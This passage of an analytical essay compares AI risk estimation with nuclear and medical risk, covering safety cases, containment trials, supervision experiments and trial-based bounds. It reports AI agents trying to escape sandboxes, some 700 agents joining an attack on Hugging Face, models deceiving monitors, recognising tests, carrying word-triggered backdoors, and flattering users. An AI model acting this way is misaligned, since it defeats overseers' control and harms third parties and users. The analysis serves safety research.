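| Input | For a reactor | For an AI agent |
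|---|---|---|
| How often trouble starts | Years of records of power cuts, leaks and so on | Attempts counted in earlier runs, often of a different model |
| Chance that a barrier fails | Repeated tests of the same type of part | Attacks on the sandbox by people and other models |
| Chance that barriers fail together | Past common failures, studies of floods and fires | Very few incidents, and the agent itself may cause the link |
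| Harm if every barrier fails | Models of how radioactive material spreads | Mostly judgement |

Developers do collect some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting teams of the company's strongest models to attack its containment by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts all fail. If each had a probability p of success, the chance that all would fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about one in 1,000. The testers could then say with 95% confidence that the success rate for attempts like those is below about one in 1,000. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million attempts without a success.

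Reactor engineers avoid this problem by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate barriers. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But a model clever enough to find a hole in its sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If one in ten sandbox failures comes from a model that can also defeat the other two barriers, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Generators can fail together too, but a model may actively look for ways to defeat several barriers. At Hugging Face, some 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack.

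An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that modern neural networks don't divide up in this way, despite the efforts of interpretability researchers. They compare the risk assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

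The adapted method starts from the features of an AI system, such as its abilities, its specialised knowledge and what it can access. The assessor traces how each could lead to harm in society, records the evidence and assumptions, and puts the likelihood and severity into broad bands, for example powers of ten. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

Bands avoid the false precision of a figure with two decimal places, but they still have to be justified. If an assessor places 50 separate risks between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, their sum lies between 0.5% and 5%. That range is only as reliable as the 50 placements, many of which will come from expert judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can give complete safety guarantees. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the list of ways things could go wrong may be more useful than the total risk estimate.

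### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT recommended that companies calculate a single number, the "Compton constant", which is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* explains that they named it after Arthur Compton's supposed estimate of the odds of a runaway reaction at the first atomic test. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes Tegmark as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and gives his own figure as 90%.

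That is a reasonable demand, but the name is unfortunate because Compton's figure is a disputed recollection. In LA-602, the physicists actually argued for safety by comparing heating with cooling, and there is no equivalent comparison for AI.

Tegmark's group ran experiments that treated supervision as a contest in which a weaker AI model tries to keep a stronger one in check. They measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in three others, which involved social deception, hidden flaws in code and a war simulation. A chess player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%, so the estimates for those three games are close to what the rating gap alone would imply.

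A 90% chance of losing control is in line with the harder games, but it is far above what the debate game suggests. Using either result as a real-world estimate assumes that supervising a superintelligence would resemble that game, and that developers would build one despite such a large capability gap and with few other protections. The experiments provide evidence on how supervision gets harder as the gap widens. The probability that "we will lose control" also depends on what companies and governments decide to do, whereas physicists calculating whether a nuclear bomb could ignite nitrogen in the atmosphere did not have to model such decisions.

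### Assuming the worst

LA-602 didn't need a probability because it assumed the worst case for the nitrogen cross-section. An AI developer could try the same approach with every uncertain quantity.

Suppose a developer has listed n ways in which a system could cause a catastrophe. The total probability P then satisfies

P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

where the p's belong to the listed mechanisms and u is the probability of a catastrophe by one that is not on the list. For a listed mechanism, the developer may find a reason why its probability can't exceed some value. For u there is nothing to examine, so the worst case is u = 1. The formula then states only that P is no greater than 1, which is true of everything. The same assumption about the size of the harm gives no limit short of extinction.

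The physicists also could not be sure that they had listed every possible reaction, a problem Bridgman raised in 1946. They had a partial answer, because any reaction would require the bomb to heat a large volume of air, and they knew roughly how much energy the bomb had. Nobody has found a similar quantity that limits the harm from an AI system's unknown capability, regardless of how that harm comes about.

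Russell makes Bridgman's point about AI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares people to chimpanzees, which don't know what a nuclear weapon is and so can't foresee one way humans could wipe them out. Humans may be just as unable to list what a superintelligence could do. Taken alone, this argument applies to any powerful new technology, since no list of risks can be proved complete. It is stronger for AI because researchers keep finding risks they hadn't listed, such as emergent misalignment.

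The physicists had an upper limit for the nitrogen cross-section, but testing doesn't provide one for an AI system's abilities. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that benchmarks, evaluations and attacks by testers establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, because testers may fail to bring out an ability that the system has.

A recent proposal from OpenAI would limit capability directly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Since developers can forecast the loss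 before training, they could also forecast when a model will cross a threshold.

Perplexity thresholds look much like a critical mass, but people would choose them, whereas a critical mass is the point at which the reaction itself changes. Nobody knows which abilities appear at a given perplexity value. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman would attach requirements to the thresholds rather than present them as safe in themselves. For the first threshold, they want to concentrate on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Perplexity could be useful as a signal to stop and check, but a developer that hadn't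 yet reached a threshold would still have no bound on the risk.

### Safety cases

If nobody can calculate the risk, a developer can still set out the reasons for thinking it acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough.

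OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for its results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

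The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, attack their own sandboxes, and keep records that an agent can't alter. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Zvi wasn't sure that following them fully would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

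By November OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxing. It also thought developers should train frontier models without live internet access. The safety case therefore depends on claims that people can test more easily than a model's intentions.

Wisakanto and colleagues identify two weaknesses. A developer who wants a manageable argument may define the conditions of use too narrowly and leave out the real danger. And if the argument is a chain, one false claim can bring down the whole case. With ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is

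0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A safety case can reduce this weakness by using separate arguments for the same conclusion, as LA-602 did. The main advantage of a safety case over a bare number is that critics can see which claim to challenge. But someone still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means, and at present the developer usually does.

### Words instead of numbers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes risk with verbal ratings such as "low". These ratings avoid false precision, but readers may interpret them very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

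"Low" is even harder to interpret for extinction, because a 1% chance, which most people would call low for rain, can be unacceptably high when lives are at stake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If a company rates the risk of a catastrophe as low without giving even a range, a reader can't tell whether it means one in 100 or one in 100 million, and no later evidence could show that the rating was wrong.

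### Could a proof do better?

Wisakanto and colleagues write that the most dependable quantitative assurances about advanced AI will be provable ones. The best-known plan for providing these is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, proposed in 2024. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will satisfy the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish that the probability of violating the specification is below some value.

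This alternative comes closest to what the bomb physicists did, because it would produce a real risk bound from stated assumptions. The whole difficulty would then be justifying those assumptions. Andrew Dickson, a critic of this approach, argued in 2024 that a proof can establish facts only about a model, not about the physical world. For some of the worst dangers, such as an engineered disease, a proof would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, along with data about the people exposed.

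A valid proof can still give a false bound if its model leaves something out. Before the Castle Bravo test, a mathematician could have used a model in which lithium-7 was inert to prove that the yield would stay below 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Even a formal guarantee is therefore subject to the argument uncertainty that Ord and colleagues describe.

Supporters can answer that a world model need not be exact, since it can allow a range of values where the facts are uncertain. They can also start with systems that people already describe precisely. Proving that software never sends data outside a network requires a specification of the software and hardware, but no theory of society. Such a proof would guarantee much less than a limit on the risk of extinction, but the guarantee is more likely to hold.

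### Should policy use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of extinction probabilities in policy. They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could be expected to accept, and that an expert's unsupported percentage is not such a reason. A good record in ordinary forecasting doesn't solve this, because it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events.

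The usual penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and practically zero for one of 0.01%. Giving 50% instead of 60% to a single ordinary event that does happen adds 0.09, which is 900 times the penalty for the 1% forecast. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare dangers a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

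One answer is that governments can't avoid taking a position, because if they do nothing, they act as though the risk were small enough to accept. Another is that high estimates don't need to be precise. Häggström's passenger would refuse whether the risk was 1% or 20%. Even the more sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, which is about one in 20,000 per year, nearly 5,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million.

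Neither answer fully meets the objection. The passenger has some idea how often cars fail to clear a gap, whereas the 0.38% is also a judgement, and dividing it by 78 years doesn't make it better supported. Sarah Erfani, who shared the panel in New Delhi with Russell, told Mint that she didn't expect "doom and gloom" within five years, and no calculation could show which of them is right. The tournament does show that informed people don't agree that the risk is negligible. Better security and outside checks make sense at any of the disputed probabilities, so nobody has to settle the number before adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind.

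Some nuclear comparisons concern institutions, so they don't depend on whether AI risk can be calculated. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, presents the nuclear industry as an example of companies that learned to regulate themselves because each could be harmed by the others' mistakes. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up a body to inspect one another's plants. AI companies could do the same even if they couldn't calculate the risks of their systems.

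Russell agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can now reliably calculate the risk of extinction from AI, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof when the risk is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments can't use such a risk to justify drastic restrictions, while Russell infers that developers can't justify releasing systems that might carry it. For reactors, the law puts the burden on the operator, who can meet it partly because engineers know the main ways a core can melt and can measure how often the parts fail. An AI developer under the same burden today would have to argue from tests and containment, without a credible figure for the remaining risk.

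## Do nuclear analogies understate how well AI risk can be bounded?

Nobody has a credible figure for the risk of nuclear war either. Physicists could calculate a critical mass, but nobody can use that physics to calculate the chance that a government will launch its missiles, that a false alarm will start a war, or that smoke from burning cities will ruin harvests on other continents. Contrasting the unknown dangers of AI with the calculable physics of a bomb therefore holds AI to a standard that nuclear risk has never met.

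Researchers understand some effects of nuclear weapons better than others. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) attributes this partly to military priorities. American planners wanted to be sure of destroying particular targets, so researchers concentrated on blast and ground shock, which they could predict well. They gave less attention to fire, which is harder to predict. They discovered the full strength of the electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electrical equipment far away, only when a high-altitude test in 1962 produced an unexpectedly large one. Scouras concludes that analysts can estimate only a lower bound on the consequences of a nuclear war. AI developers are in a similar position, because evaluations show only the least that a system can do.

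### The climate after a nuclear war

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could affect the atmosphere. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) calculated that the smoke could block enough sunlight to cause months of freezing temperatures. They estimated that 100 megatons of explosions would be enough to cause this in a northern summer, and expected a real war to involve more than 5,000 megatons.

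To predict the cooling, a modeller first needs the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, which is roughly

S = A × F × b × e × (1 − w)

where A is the area that burns, F is the fuel per unit of area, b is the share of the fuel that burns, e is the soot produced per kilogram burned, and w is the share of soot that rain washes out on the way up. None of these is a constant of nature. Suppose each of the five factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the typical error in S is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If they all point the same way, it is a factor of 32. The modeller then has to work out how high the soot rises, how long it stays there and how the climate responds. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by the main scientific advisers to the US government, uncertainty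 accumulates at every step from the explosion to its effects on society.

The apparent stability of the original team's estimates was weak evidence, as with Oppenheimer's estimate of the critical mass, because the inputs had changed a great deal. The team had first projected average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land. In 1990 Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, gave 10 to 20°C for midsummer in the northern mid-latitudes. Their new figures for some fuels, such as construction timber, were between a third and a half of the earliest ones, but their figure for soot per kilogram of fuel was five or six times higher. They also now expected rain to remove at most 10 to 25% of the soot, rather than 25 to 50% of the smoke. They acknowledged that these changes largely offset one another.

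Later estimates have varied more. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes a 2008 study of a large war that found cooling of 7 to 8°C for years, with 4°C remaining after a decade. For a much smaller war between India and Pakistan, Mills and colleagues predicted cooling of 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C at the peak. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos used the same war scenario and the same climate model, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The results differed because the two groups disagreed about how much fuel the cities contain and whether it would burn as a firestorm, which sends soot much higher.

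*Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Nearly all of those deaths depend on soot rising high into the atmosphere, and Reisner's group thinks most of the soot would stay lower.

More than forty years after the first calculation, specialists still disagree about whether a regional nuclear war would cause a global famine. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that university scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Los Alamos fits this pattern, but a third study, from Lawrence Livermore, fits it less well. It found a stronger effect than Reisner's group did and a shorter-lived one than Mills's group did. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear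 war expects to report in 2027.

### The chance of a nuclear war

Estimates of probability differ even more. The table gives some that Scouras collected and two from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of specialists on the subject. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Probability |
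|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy, soon after 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis leading to war | Between 1 in 3 and even |
| McGeorge Bundy, his security adviser, in 1988 | The same | Up to 1 in 100 |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack somewhere within ten years | Median 20%, answers from 0 to 100% |
| Richard Garwin, physicist, 2007 | A terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city | 20% per year |
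| David Albright, weapons analyst, 2005 | A terrorist nuclear attack | About 1% in ten years |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045 | Median 5% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | Median 1% |

Kennedy and Bundy had sat in the same meetings, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least 33. A few of the other estimates can now be compared with what happened. If the annual risk had been 20% since 2007, as Garwin estimated, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 1.4%. An estimate of 1% in ten years is much harder to test, because nearly every forecaster expected a decade without an attack.

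The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) attributes the difficulty to a lack of direct evidence and to the importance of human intentions. The reactor engineer's method is also hard to apply to deterrence. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has tried, notes that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas a crisis can be more or less dangerous, and analysts struggle to say which of two crises was worse. He still thinks an estimate good to within one or two powers of ten is useful. Such an estimate can distinguish a deterrent that fails once in a few centuries, which needs urgent attention, from one that fails once in 100 million years, which doesn't.

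### What the lower standard is worth

So the contrast between exact nuclear science and guesswork about AI is partly false. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* calls the usual comparison of AI to a sudden nuclear strike misleadingly simple. It proposes that AI disrupts global systems in a way more like the uncertain, cascading effects of nuclear winter.

If nobody can bound the risk of nuclear war, that corrects the comparison with AI but leaves both risks unbounded. Governments have lived with the nuclear risk since 1945, but they may have been lucky. According to Scouras, the US Department of Defense leaves nuclear winter out of its planning.

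Physics also limits nuclear danger more than this argument allows. A country can't build a bomb without fissile material, which inspectors can weigh, and the world has about 12,500 warheads whose yields are roughly known. These quantities limit how much blast and fallout a war could cause, whoever starts it and for whatever reason. This limit is one reason Scouras can argue that nuclear war, though it might kill billions, would not end the human species. The 1983 paper was less definite. No comparable stock limits what an AI system could do.

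Forecasters seem to disagree less about nuclear weapons, too. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8% among nuclear experts and 4% among superforecasters, a factor of two difference. For extinction caused by AI, experts and superforecasters differed by about a factor of eight. However, these are different events, and only 12 nuclear experts answered.

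The practice of comparing ways to reduce risk without knowing the total does carry over to AI. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for crises, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. That estimate is also a judgement, but people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 5% can both want it halved. The National Academies' 2023 report likewise finds that comparing options can be more useful than estimating the overall risk. AI developers can compare containment measures in the same way to learn which helps most, though they would still not know how much risk remains.

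### Testing in small steps

Developers can test AI gradually, which gives it a practical advantage over the bomb. A miniature Trinity at a thousandth of the size would not have exploded at all because, as Hamming remarked of that first atomic test, "either you have a critical mass or you do not". The full-size bomb destroyed itself along with many of the instruments near it. Hamming's remark slightly overstates the difficulty of testing on a small scale, since Los Alamos tested its explosives without plutonium and its uranium in subcritical assemblies, and weapon designers later ran experiments that released no more nuclear energy than a few kilograms of TNT.

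A developer can train a network at a thousandth of the planned size, and it will still work, though less well. The developer can save copies throughout training, run each copy on the same question as often as necessary, and record every number it computes. Anthropic's researchers could remove a model's internal representation of a test as fictional and rerun the test, whereas no one could have rerun Trinity with a single change. The developer can also widen access in stages, for instance from simulated tools to real tools in a sandbox to a few hundred outside users, and go back a stage if something goes wrong.

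Fermi's team worked this way when they built the Chicago pile layer by layer, and the reasons it was safe make a fair checklist. They could predict what would happen at the next layer from what they measured at the current one, each step was small, and they could undo a step because the cadmium would stop the reaction.

For trained networks, measurements at one step often don't predict results at the next. For example, emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and much more common in stronger ones. A careful developer who started with small networks would have seen little sign of the problem and continued with more confidence.

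Other failures are too rare for tests before release to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10 million. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Some failures also need conditions that testers don't create. A test of one agent could not have revealed that hundreds would join the same attack, as they did at Hugging Face.

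A mild example of this occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery. It withdrew the update within days of receiving complaints.

That episode supports both sides, because gradual testing missed the problem but withdrawing the update kept the harm small. OpenAI could withdraw it because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may evade shutdown. Gradual testing therefore gives better protection against common, visible and reversible failures than against those that prompt comparisons with nuclear weapons.

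### Does AI have a critical mass?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may have a threshold like a nuclear pile's. No known law establishes that it does, so the nuclear analogy might seem to lose its most frightening part.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates two sudden changes that people often confuse. The first is the historical jump in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. The second change happens inside a single pile of uranium, which reacts very little as builders add material until it passes the critical mass, and then reacts faster than anyone could assemble it. The analogy with AI is to this second change. AI systems that help to improve AI may make little difference until they reach some level of ability,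 beyond which each improvement may lead to more than one further improvement.

Grace argues that the pile's threshold explains hardly any of the historical jump. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions. Nuclear ones are far stronger because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and no energy source lies in between. Nothing in AI obviously corresponds to that gap. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if critical mass prevented small, weak nuclear bombs, spreading the gain evenly over those years would still have meant about a thousand years of normal progress every year. The abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons is therefore no evidence that AI will arrive abruptly.

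That leaves the chain reaction itself. Suppose each improvement to an AI system makes r further improvements possible. If r stays below 1, one initial improvement eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. This is the arithmetic of Fermi's pile, with r in place of k.

The resemblance may stop there, because Fermi could treat k as nearly constant while his pile ran. One uranium-235 nucleus is like another, and the reaction used up almost none of them. Improvements to AI differ from one another, and they may become harder to find or have to wait for new chips and slow experiments. If r starts at 1.2 but falls by a tenth with each round, the rounds grow at first, then shrink, and add up to only about eight times the first improvement. In a bomb, k also falls below 1 as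 the metal expands, but by then the bomb has released its energy. Whether AI research would level off early, as in this example, or only after a very large gain, as in a bomb, depends on how fast r falls, and nobody has a theory that predicts the rate.

A large sphere of uranium-235 would have been as dangerous in 1930 as it is now, even though no physicist then knew that fission existed or could have calculated the critical mass. Similarly, the lack of a known law for a dangerous threshold in AI is good evidence against one only if researchers would probably have found the law by now had the threshold existed. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a dangerous threshold, and thinks it 95% likely that such a threshold would still be unexplained today. Learning that no law is known should lower that 20% only to about 19%.

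Ignorance shouldn't raise the risk estimate either, because it isn't evidence of danger. But it means that an AI developer can't stay well below a known threshold, as a nuclear engineer can by using half the critical mass, or even know whether AI has such a threshold.

### How much can trials prove?

Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and aircraft builders flew before they had a good theory of wings. People still made both medicine and flight much safer by trying things, recording the failures and changing what they did. Perhaps AI can also be made safer this way, without a first-principles calculation.

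Trials can produce a genuine risk bound, as in the example of 3,000 failed attacks on a sandbox. For any number n of independent trials without a failure, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule needs no knowledge of why failures happen.

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, illustrates this rule. American regulators approved it in August 1998, after about 10,000 infants had received it in trials. It caused a dangerous blockage of the bowel in roughly one infant in 10,000, so the expected number of extra cases in the trials was only about one, too few to stand out from the cases that occur anyway. Doctors noticed the problem once hundreds of thousands of infants had been vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the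 vaccine in October 1999.

By the rule, a trial needs 30,000 vaccinated infants to exclude a risk of one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. These trials ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not a smaller one. Health agencies later found an extra risk of between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000, which they judged well worth accepting. Trial and error worked here because the harm was limited to the vaccinated infants, doctors could recognise it, and the manufacturer could stop supplying the vaccine.

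The same rule gives only a weak bound on the risk of nuclear war. The world has gone 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. If the chance were the same every year, we could infer from this record only that the chance is below about 3.7% a year. At that upper limit, the chance of an attack within the next twenty years would be slightly more than half.

More trials can't safely bound the risk of a catastrophe that nobody could recover from. To show that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs 3/p trials, and if the true rate is p, those trials will include three failures on average. A vaccine maker can accept that possibility when the failure is a treatable bowel blockage, but nobody can accept it when the first failure would cause extinction and end the testing.

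The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, had put a test cabin through more than 15,000 simulated flights before it cracked. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 real flights. The test cabin lasted longer because engineers had earlier pumped it to well above its normal pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal at its weakest points. A developer who tests one version of a model and releases a slightly different one takes a similar risk. Many developers update their models every few months, and strictly, each update sets n back to zero.

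An attacker can search for requests that make a model fail, whereas metal does not search for the conditions that will crack it. A model that fails on one in a billion randomly chosen requests will fail every time for an attacker who has found such a request. Betley's team trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared. Millions of ordinary trials without that word would have given a very low bound on the failure rate, but the bound would not have held for anyone who knew the word. If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in trials may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, however many trials are run.

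### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest case for relying on experience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people kept control of them. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so society will run something like a long series of trials with rising stakes.

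On this view, it is neither possible nor necessary to calculate a bound on the worst case in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on resilience, which is society's ability to limit the damage from unforeseen failures and recover from them. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and treat deception by models as an engineering problem that developers can detect and work on.

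Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think people adopt AI far less cautiously than the essay assumes, and point to professionals who began using chatbots for work without waiting for approval. They also expect the most important early use to be inside AI companies, where systems that speed up research don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Promoting a system for good behaviour also works only if its behaviour in minor tasks predicts what it will do with more power, which it doesn't if the system behaves well in order to be trusted.

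OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy protected nobody. But people noticed and investigated the attack, and the damage was limited, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve. One recoverable incident can't show whether the next will be recoverable. On that question, the two sides' underlying disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, which the nuclear record is little help in settling.

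Drug trials limit harm in a way that doesn't depend on settling this. A trial with 1,000 volunteers can't harm many more than 1,000 people, however badly the researchers have misunderstood the drug, because a pill doesn't spread from person to person. The limit comes from the number of people exposed, not an estimate of the failure rate. An AI developer could claim a similar limit for a system with access to very little, provided the barriers around it hold. Once the system can copy itself, write to other computers or persuade people outside the trial, the number of users no longer limits the number of people it can harm.
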